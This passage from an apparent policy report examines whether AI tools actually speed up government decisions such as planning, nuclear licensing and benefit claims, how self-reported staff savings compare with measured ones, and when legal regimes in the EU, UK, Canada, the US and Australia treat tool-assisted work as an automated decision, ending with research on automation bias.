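Here p is the task's share of the elapsed time, and s is the share of the task's time that the tool saves. The assessment takes 2 of the 40 days, so p is 5%. If the tool saves 58% of the assessment time, the decision takes 40 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.58), or 38.8 days, and the applicant gets an answer about one day sooner. Even a tool that did the assessment instantly would save only two days.

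If the assessment takes 15 hours of work and colleagues spend another 10 on the case, the tool saves 8.7 of the 25 staff hours. The council could truthfully say that the tool saves 58% of assessment time, 35% of staff time or 3% of the applicant's wait.

Saving 58% of the assessment time would halve the total only if the assessment took up 86% of the eight weeks. Otherwise the council has to reduce the waiting. It could register applications in one day instead of five, ask for revised drawings during the consultation, and have an officer ready when the replies come in. These changes and the faster assessment would bring the total down to 19.8 days, but only 1.2 of the 20.2 days saved would come directly from the faster assessment.

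The formula leaves out indirect effects, which may be larger. A tool that spots a missing drawing on the first day could save the applicant a week. Faster assessments can also shorten the queue. In our example, the council might receive and decide 10 applications a week, with 20 waiting for an officer. If the tool lets officers decide 12 a week, the queue will be gone in ten weeks. If the council instead uses the saving to cut its planning staff by a sixth, it will still decide 10 a week, and applicants will wait as long as before.

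### Shorter reviews at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and nuclear fuel plants. In June 2026 its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

Reviews have become shorter. The NRC finished its review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) describes another review, for a reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority wants to build at Clinch River. The staff cut five months from that schedule and issued the final safety evaluation in June 2026, less than a year after accepting the application. The Authority still did not have its permit, which required a hearing and a decision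 by the commissioners.

These figures compare the time a review took with the time the NRC had planned for it. To isolate the effect of AI, we would need to compare similar reviews with and without it, and a great deal else changed in the same period:

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to license more efficiently |
| May 2025 | A presidential order set deadlines of 18 months for new reactors and 12 for keeping existing ones running |
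| 2025 | The NRC introduced SimplifAI, its first internal AI tool |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 357 staff left and 72 joined |
| March 2026 | The NRC finalised new licensing rules for advanced reactors |
| June 2026 | The NRC reorganised its offices |

POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes the deadlines. The timing suggests that AI contributed little to the earlier reductions. TerraPower's review began in 2024, before SimplifAI existed. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that parallel reviews and better management had already cut construction permit schedules by up to eight months. In March 2026, most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

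On the other hand, the agency has lost staff. Fewer reviewers would normally mean longer reviews, so AI may have prevented delays that don't show up in the figures. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

The NRC's usual measure, the share of completed reviews that finished on schedule, leaves out requests that are still open, so it can also stay high while applicants wait longer. In each quarter from October 2025 to June 2026, between 98% and 100% of the licence amendment reviews it completed for operating reactors met the statutory milestone. But plant owners submitted 358 requests in those nine months and the agency completed 244 reviews, so open requests rose from 192 to 310. A 43-day government shutdown explains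 part of the increase.

SimplifAI could still make decisions faster, depending on where staff use it. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi describes its use on requests to raise a reactor's output, which can involve about 120 technical areas and 17 branches of the agency. Project managers use it to prepare meetings and check that applications have the required elements. Technical reviewers are testing it for comparing applications with precedents and with the agency's past questions.

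The comparison with past questions may do the most to cut elapsed time. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, analysed more than 1,200 documents and found that dealings between the NRC and applicants consist mainly of exchanges of information. From April to June 2026, the agency sent fuel facilities 103 requests for additional information and received 29 answers, leaving 161 requests open. AI can help a reviewer find a gap in the first week instead of the tenth, but the applicant's engineers still have to do the missing analysis.

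FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a team in an Energy Department experiment used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. The work normally takes a team four to six weeks. But it is done before the regulator accepts the application, so the saving would not shorten the official review time.

Changes in procedure can save far more time without speeding up any task. Contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application, often took years. Under a rule the NRC finalised in October 2026, these hearings will start soon after the agency admits an objection, rather than after the technical review ends. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the rule limits hearings to 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on the complexity of the case.

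### Self-reported and measured savings

The UK government has run larger trials of everyday office AI, but they mostly measure how much time staff believe they saved. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies who had Copilot, an LLM assistant inside programs such as Word and Outlook, for the last three months of 2024. It reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. The government called the methodology "robust" in a statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025).

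The 26-minute figure comes from a survey in which 7,115 users estimated their average daily saving by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Users who liked Copilot may have been more likely to reply, and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without it.

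The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the same trial, looked more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For one week, staff kept diaries recording each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would normally have done the task. The department analysed 300 diaries and counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the answer to either question was no.

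| Task | Average hours saved, as first reported | After both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Searching for information | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The second adjustment is probably too strict, because extra analysis may be worth having. But the table shows how much of a reported saving can come from work that staff would not otherwise have done, or from output that nobody used.

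The department also timed six people doing set tasks with Copilot and five doing them without it. An analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
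| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Copilot users summarised reports much faster and more accurately, but were slower and less accurate at data analysis, even though the diaries had shown time savings there. They finished the slides nearly eight minutes sooner, but the slides would have needed correcting. With only 11 participants, differences in skill could explain much of this, so the results are better treated as a reason for caution about self-reports than as estimates of Copilot's effect.

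The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Some staff said they had spent the time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

A longer trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, involving 3,549 staff over six months, put the saving at 19 minutes a day (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*). It focused on central office staff and excluded frontline staff, so it provides little evidence of how quickly the department decides benefit claims.

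The saving on many tasks (s in the formula) is probably larger with current models than in these trials, which tested tools from 2024 and early 2025. But a better model does not by itself change p, the task's share of the wait.

### Costs that can cancel a saving

A fair estimate of staff time also has to include the work that a tool creates. Here is an invented example for an agency that decides 10,000 cases a year:

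| Effect | Minutes per case |
|---|---|
| Faster reading and drafting | 60 saved |
| Preparing data (2,000 hours a year) | 12 lost |
| Checking outputs | 15 lost |
| Corrections (5 hours each, in 2% of cases) | 6 lost |
| Additional appeals (20 hours each, in 1% of cases) | 12 lost |
| Net effect | 15 saved |

If additional appeals arose in 2.25% of cases instead of 1%, the saving would disappear. But a tool that made decisions more accurate would reduce corrections and appeals, and could save more than the original hour.

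Data preparation is easy to overlook because it often happens before timing starts. Some councils, for example, needed weeks to redact and format data for PlanAI. Sall told MeriTalk that the NRC was filling gaps in the descriptions attached to its records, partly to reduce its data scientists' manual work. Some of this preparation is done only once, so it adds less time per case as the agency handles more cases. Checking is repeated for every case, and fully verifying an output against its sources could take much longer than the 15 minutes assumed here.

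Appeals also affect elapsed time. In the planning example, the tool saved each applicant 1.2 working days. Suppose it also led the council to wrongly refuse one more applicant in every 100, who then won an appeal after 26 weeks. That would add 130 working days for one person, or an average of 1.3 days per applicant, which is more than the tool saved. A three-month trial would miss this delay because it would end before the appeals did. Another body may also pay much of the cost of the appeals.

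### How to measure the effect on speed

Deciding at random who gets a tool first is the best way to separate its effect from other changes. The 12 councils joining the PlanAssist trial will do so in three groups, so MHCLG could draw the order by lot. It could then compare councils that have the tool with councils still waiting for it, over the same months. A new planning law or a fall in applications would affect both groups.

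To measure elapsed time, the ministry should randomise whole councils rather than individual applications. If officers use the tool on half their applications, the time they save may also shorten the queue for the other half, and a comparison of the two halves would not show this benefit. With only 12 councils, though, one unusual council could distort the result. The ministry could estimate staff hours more precisely by also randomising applications within each council.

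The councils' software should log when each application arrives, when consultees reply, when an officer starts work and when the council issues its decision. These times would show directly how much of the wait the task takes up. The results should include the slowest tenth of cases and those still open, because a council can lower its average decision time by finishing easy applications first while difficult ones wait.

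Agencies may be tempted to measure only how AI improves individual tasks. The NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said in September 2026 that success would mean less administrative work for inspectors and faster access to information for reviewers, without a loss of quality, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. These goals are sensible, but an agency could meet them all without issuing licences any sooner.

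Experienced officers should also score a sample of decisions without knowing which ones involved the tool. If 80% of decisions are normally satisfactory, they would need to score about 1,100 decisions made with the tool and 1,100 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75% at the usual 5% significance level.

Finally, the evaluators should follow each case until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeals have ended, and record how many decisions were overturned. Neighbours cannot appeal against a planning approval, so the scored sample should include plenty of approvals.

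## When support becomes a delegated decision in law

An agency saves the most staff time when officials spend only a few seconds on each case, or no time at all. As officials spend less time on each case, decision support at some point becomes a delegated decision. Legal systems draw this line in different places, and crossing it can make a decision unlawful or require the agency to explain the decision and let people contest it.

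Under EU and UK data protection law, the special rules on automated decisions apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. The EU's AI Act and a Canadian government directive instead apply based on a system's purpose, and human involvement is one of the duties they can impose.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour.

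Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define, but the regulation gives two examples, automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes two conclusions from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. The first is that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", so an agency can't avoid Article 22's rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" on every case. The second is that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains.

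A solely automated decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Public bodies will usually need authorisation in law, since a benefit claim is not a contract and a claimant who needs the money can't freely refuse consent. Germany's administrative procedure law, for example, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. A computer could therefore calculate a fixed fee but couldn't decide whether a house extension takes too much light from a neighbour.

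### The SCHUFA judgment

A bank in Germany refused a woman a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it told her the score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a business secret, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A German court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. SCHUFA argued that it only did preparatory work and that the bank made the decision.

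The Court ruled against SCHUFA in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the remaining question was whether a score had a significant effect. The Court treated the score itself as the decision because the German court had found that the bank "draws strongly" on it and that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

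The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. When a decision falls under Article 22, the person it affects is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the Court had treated only the bank as the decision-maker, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have explained the score because it had not calculated it.

The same gap can arise when a public body buys risk scores from a contractor or gets them from another agency. It is less likely when an agency builds its own model, since the agency can explain both the score and the decision. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, suggest that courts might treat cases without this gap differently. But that may not help the agency much if its officials refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because their review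 probably isn't meaningful.

The "draws strongly" test is also hard to apply. The same score can count as a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does. Verfassungsblog points out that a credit agency must give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Data protection lawyers Boardman and Lölfing note that credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision on the score alone. They therefore think the ruling rests on a questionable premise and does not extend to scores that are only one factor among several.

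It is also hard to prove how much an official relied on a tool's score. How often the outcome follows the score does not show this, as with the planning reports that officers approved unchanged. Only cases in which the tool was wrong can show it, and someone challenging a single decision will rarely have data on those.

### Enforcement since SCHUFA

Regulators have since applied the ruling to other companies. In Austria, a consumer applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the contract and then rejected the application within about a minute. The supplier had used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, Austria's data protection authority found in September 2025 that no human had been involved.

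The supplier could rely on the contract exception for its automated screening, but KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no consent and no authorising law. The authority therefore banned KSV1870 from calculating scores about this person for automated decisions without consent. It also found that neither company had given the consumer enough information. A public body's legal authority to automate a decision may therefore not cover the company that provides the score.

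In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified in case C-203/22 that the duty to explain covers the procedure and principles an organisation actually applied. If the organisation believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put the matter to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer, as Rijo explains. In September 2025, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company 492,000 euros for answering rejected credit card applicants with standard text.

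In the largest case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Some deactivations were temporary, but drivers still lost their Uber income during them. Uber has appealed. If the finding stands, it will be relevant to agencies that automatically stop a benefit when a model flags a claim, even if an official later investigates and restores the payments.

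### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. It lists specific uses as high-risk in eight areas, including public benefits, law enforcement, and migration and asylum. Planning permission is not one of the eight. High-risk systems may operate, but they must meet requirements that include accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list. They were open for consultation from May 2026 and are not binding. According to the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. A tool that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk even if a case handler makes the decision. A tool that only flags benefit claims for investigation is also high-risk,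 because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

A listed system can still be exempt if it does not materially influence the outcome. The provider, which is usually the developer, has to show that at least one of these conditions applies:

| Condition | Example from the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders |
| Improving work a person has already completed | Flagging errors in a finished assessment |
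| Detecting departures from past decision patterns | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones |
| A preparatory task | Listing the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim |

A task stops being preparatory when the system evaluates the particular case. The Commission compares two chatbots for officials who handle claims. One answers questions about facts, such as the applicant's age, and can be exempt. The other answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility and is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision.

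A listed system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Linking a claimant's records can be a preparatory task, but using the linked records to predict whether the claimant will commit fraud is profiling. In the Commission's customs example, scoring a consignment's risk from its route, description and payment method is not profiling, because it evaluates the goods and not a person.

Summaries are difficult to classify. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, as long as the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But it would not treat labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" as a narrow procedural task, and it would exempt the visa tool only if the tool hides no documents. A summary also separates useful information from less useful information, and officials who read only the summary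 do not see what it omits. The exemption therefore depends heavily on officials reading the originals, and the provider, who assesses whether the tool qualifies, has little control over whether they do.

The draft also closes some loopholes. An agency can't split a recommendation tool into search, summary and drafting modules and claim an exemption for each if together they materially influence individual decisions. The European Commission explains that a general-purpose system may count as high-risk if its supplier markets it for almost any use without consistently excluding high-risk uses. An agency that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to assess benefit claims may itself have to meet the provider's obligations.

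The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that introduces a fraud model in mid-2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for about three years before the requirements apply, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the model.

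### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Organisations may generally make significant decisions that are solely automated, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

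The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. Such decisions need explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract or a legal basis. Asylum claims often depend on the applicant's religion or politics, so the Home Office would need to satisfy one of those conditions if a caseworker simply adopted the outcome a tool suggested.

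The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what it expects of the human reviewer in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) Here are its criteria, applied to a benefits officer whose system proposes stopping a payment:

| The reviewer should | What this means for the officer |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Review the proposal before the payment stops |
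| Be able to influence the outcome | Be able to keep the payment going |
| Have the discretion and authority to change it | Not need a manager's permission to disagree with the system |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Know what the score measures and how often it is wrong |
| Take account of the relevant data and factors | Look at the claimant's records as well as the score |

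The officer has to meet these criteria in every case. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and checks 500 at random, the other 9,500 still legally count as solely automated, though the spot checks can help the agency measure errors.

Some other kinds of human work don't count as involvement in the decision either. Designing the system happens too early to affect a particular case, and entering data doesn't influence how the system decides. An appeal comes too late, because the reviewer has to be involved before the decision takes effect. The ICO also wants organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, since a complex profile is hard for a reviewer to challenge.

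The officials who reviewed high-scoring applications for Dutch childcare allowance would probably have failed part of this test, because they didn't know why the model had given a file a high score. Whether that made the whole decision solely automated would depend on how much they relied on the score rather than on what they found in the file.

Systems with fixed rules are harder to classify. The ICO says that software applying a simple rule set by a person may not be making its own decision, as when a shop's system rejects a type of payment card. It would seem weak for a government to argue that Robodebt's averaging formula was also just a rule, because the system used a person's income records to work out a debt, and the ICO treats determining how much tax someone owes as having a legal effect. The AI Act, however, would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of an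 AI system requires software to infer how to produce its outputs.

The ICO's criteria are still a draft, published in March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO indicated that the final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027.

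There is evidence from recruitment that organisations misjudge whether their tools support decisions or make them. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO found many employers described their tools as decision support, although there was often no meaningful human involvement. Public bodies may judge this more accurately, but their descriptions of their own tools are not enough to show it.

### Canada and the United States

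Canada's federal government avoids much of this difficulty by setting a lower threshold. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It applies when a federal department uses such a system to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. A department can't avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer. The directive covers systems with fixed rules as well as machine learning.

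The directive's requirements depend on the impact of the decision, which it divides into four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. This lets the government cover many tools without treating all of them as dangerous. However, each department assigns a level to its own system, and that choice determines whether a person must make the final decision.

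In the United States, the main federal test is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office sent to agencies in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal, among other precautions. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or grant a waiver.

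The memorandum gives no threshold for when an output becomes a principal basis. Suppose a model flags a benefit claim, and an investigator finds undeclared savings and stops the payments. The investigator stopped them mainly because of the savings, but the flag was the principal basis for opening the investigation. Whether the model is high-impact therefore depends on whether the agency considers the investigation itself a significant action.

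Agencies apply the test to their own systems, and they marked only about 12% of the uses in the 2025 inventory as high-impact. The low share may accurately reflect how many uses are routine, or some agencies may be describing a tool's output as one input among many when staff seldom depart from it. The inventory alone can't show which. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so it does not by itself give an applicant a right to sue.

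### Australia and the letter that was not a decision

In most of the earlier examples, the person affected wants the law to recognise that a machine decided. Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer who owed tax and interest, had the opposite problem. In 2014 Pintarich received a letter from the tax office offering to settle for a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars, stated to include interest. An officer had entered information into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template. Pintarich paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest.

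In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a letter from the tax office contained a decision to waive Pintarich's remaining interest. The judges held, by two to one, that it did not, because a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The tax office had sent the letter, but no official had concluded that Pintarich should not have to pay the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of "decision" had to adapt to automated systems and that people should be able to rely on such letters.

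The case involved a template, not machine learning, and an officer who hadn't intended the result. But under the majority's test, if an AI system refuses a claim that no official has considered, the agency might argue that there is no decision for a court to review. That argument would become stronger as the agency automated more of its work.

Some Australian statutes prevent this by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Social security law, for example, attributes such decisions to the head of the responsible department. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on one in late 2024.

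A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also applies when a program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, so having a human sign off on the decision will not be enough to avoid it. The reform requires only disclosure and does not settle whether a computer's output is a decision that a court can review.

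### Four tools under six tests

The table shows how the tests would apply to four tools if a public body in each place used them. The digitiser converts maps of planning restrictions into digital form, the summariser condenses asylum interviews, the third tool drafts a recommendation on an individual's application, and the fourth ranks benefit claims for investigation. The results in the table are interpretations of the rules rather than court rulings.

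| Test | Map digitiser | Interview summariser | Drafted recommendation | Fraud ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Outside | Outside if the caseworker considers the evidence | Inside if the officer's review is token | Inside if a high score automatically stops payments |
| EU AI Act | Outside | Listed, but possibly exempt | High-risk for benefits, outside for planning | High-risk |
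| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Outside | Outside if the caseworker considers the evidence | Inside if the officer doesn't meaningfully review each case | Inside if a high score automatically stops payments |
| Canada's directive | Probably outside | Probably inside | Inside | Inside |
| US, M-25-21 | Outside | Outside unless the summary is a principal basis | High-impact if the draft is a principal basis | High-impact if the score is a principal basis for a significant action |
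| Australia's disclosure rule | Probably outside | Arguable | Inside | Probably inside |

The map digitiser falls outside all or nearly all of the tests because it does not assess people. Rules about decisions are therefore a poor way to catch a misplaced conservation area, since the error occurs before any decision about a homeowner begins.

The summariser's legal status is the least certain. Under the GDPR and the UK rules, it depends on whether the caseworker reads the transcript or relies on the summary. The software is the same in both cases, so an agency can't show that its use is lawful by testing the software alone.

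Whether the AI Act treats the recommendation tool as high-risk depends largely on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A tool that drafts refusals of housing benefit is high-risk, while one that drafts refusals of planning permission for an extension is not, even if both work the same way. This is defensible as a general rule because losing a benefit usually does more harm, but some planning decisions matter a great deal, such as whether a disabled person can adapt their home.

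### Why policy-making is mostly outside

Most of these tests concern a decision about a particular person. A tool that sorts 50,000 consultation responses doesn't decide anything about the people who wrote them. If the tool misses a flaw in a proposed benefit rule and the minister adopts the rule, the mistake may affect every future claimant. Article 22 might apply if a computer later uses the rule to refuse a claim, but the claimant could not use Article 22 to challenge how officials summarised the consultation.

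The AI Act's list covers systems for influencing how people vote in elections and referendums, but does not generally cover tools for sorting comments or drafting rules. Canada's directive applies to decisions and assessments about clients. The "principal basis" test in the United States could in theory cover more, because it includes actions that affect safety. If an agency adopted an AI-written aviation rule with little change, the draft could well be a principal basis for it. However, the Environmental Protection Agency did not take that view of its pilot for summarising comments.

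Policy should be treated separately. A right to explain one's circumstances to a human reviewer makes sense for a benefit claim, but a regulation that applies to millions of people has no single case to review. Policy officials need a way to show that they considered the important evidence, and the tests of automated decisions were not designed for that.

### Decisions made in stages

Even in individual cases, it can be hard to tell at which stage the decision is made. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale argue that Article 22 of the GDPR fits poorly with processes that combine several automated and human stages.

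One concern is that an agency may involve people in most but not all cases. Canada's immigration department, for example, has used a model that can find straightforward visitor visa applicants eligible and sends the other applications to officers. This form of selective automation is fairly benign because the model cannot refuse anyone. If an agency instead had officers review the best 95% of applications and let software refuse the other 5%, it could still report a very high rate of human review, even though the applicants who most needed that review would not get it.

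It can also be unclear which stage has the significant effect. In a fraud investigation, the model produces a score, a team leader opens a case, an official suspends payments, and another official finds nothing wrong. The suspension may have cost the claimant a month's rent. Someone else with the same score may have had a brief check and noticed nothing. Binns and Veale ask whether a decision is significant because of what it could do or only because of what it did. If only the actual effect counts, the agency can't know in advance which people Article 22 protects. For a similar problem, the ICO's draft recommends that an organisation apply the safeguards to everyone if it can't reliably separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who won't.

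Early automation can also rule out some outcomes before an official is involved. If software removes 900 of 1,000 grant applications, an official can choose carefully among the remaining 100, but that care cannot help the applicants already removed. Binns and Veale therefore warn that focusing on the last step can draw attention away from earlier steps that matter more. They doubt that courts and regulators will find an interpretation that is clear, fair and consistent in all these situations.

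Two years later, SCHUFA resolved part of this problem by allowing an earlier stage to count as the decision. It is less helpful for tools that shape a decision without producing a clear verdict. The effect of a low credit score is easy to trace, since the bank refuses the loan. But if a summary leaves out a beating, it may be impossible to establish whether the omission led the caseworker to disbelieve the applicant.

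### The case for a more permissive rule

The UK's new rule reflects a long-standing argument that Article 22 discourages useful automation. In 2021, a government taskforce on regulatory reform recommended removing it, saying it made automating routine processes costly and impractical. Some decisions require little judgement, and people may prefer a correct answer today to the same answer from an official in three weeks. A human reviewer doesn't necessarily improve the result, and may be less consistent than the system.

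A ban can also encourage token reviews. If a process is lawful only when it includes a reviewer, an agency has a reason to employ someone to approve outputs, even if that person changes nothing. It might be better to admit that the system decides, publish how accurate it is, and have the reviewer spend their time on the people who object. The UK rule allows this for most decisions that don't involve sensitive data.

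The European Commission has also proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups that opposes the proposal, says it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text EU governments were discussing appeared to have dropped this change.

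The main weakness of a permissive rule is that it relies on people to object. Most recipients in Robodebt's early pilots, for example, did not contact the agency. People may lose money they are entitled to because they are ill, have moved house, don't understand the letter or assume the computer must be right. A prohibition protects them without requiring them to do anything, but only if the official's review is more than a formality.

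The argument for automation is therefore much stronger for approvals than for refusals. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, and software can safely approve 7,000 of them. Officials could spend all their time on the other 3,000, and nobody would be refused without a person considering the case. If each claim used to get 15 minutes, each remaining claim could get 50 with the same staff. The agency would still have to check for wrongful approvals, and for groups of applicants who wait longer because the software rarely approves them. Officials might also treat the lack of an automatic approval as a sign that something is wrong with the claim.

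## How officials use what the machine gives them

An official can have all the authority and training that the ICO asks for and still miss a system's error, or "correct" something that was right. Many of these legal tests assume that an official who can correct a system will do so when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. An official might act on a mistaken fraud flag, for example, or overlook an obvious problem because the software raised no flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is usually better than one's own judgement.

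The override rate, the share of outputs that the official changes or rejects, doesn't separate useful corrections from harmful ones. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The official corrects 60 of its 100 errors but also overrules 63 outputs that were right. The override rate is 12%, which looks like active supervision, but the final decisions are right in only 897 cases, three fewer than if the official had accepted every output.

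### Members of the public with a risk score

Some of the most detailed experiments date from 2019 and used members of the public, not officials. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants in the United States and estimated the chance that each would be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. At random, some participants also saw a risk model's estimate. The researchers knew what had actually happened, because courts had released all of these defendants, and scored each answer like this:

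score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the defendant complied and 0.51 if not.

| | Average score | Compliant defendants wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model's estimate | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the model's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

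Seeing the model's estimate made people more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying it. Only 24% of those who saw the estimate did better than the model. Participants who felt more confident did worse on average. Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw.

Participants also used the same advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When the model gave a higher risk than people had estimated without it, participants moved 68% of the way towards the model's estimate for Black defendants and 54% of the way for white defendants. They went above the model's estimate in 30% of their answers about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. This was partly because participants added risk for earlier convictions, which the model had already counted and which were more common among the Black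 defendants.

Later that year, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reported a larger version of the experiment with 1,156 people. Another 732 people estimated whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. As before, the model's advice improved people's predictions, but they still did worse than the model alone.

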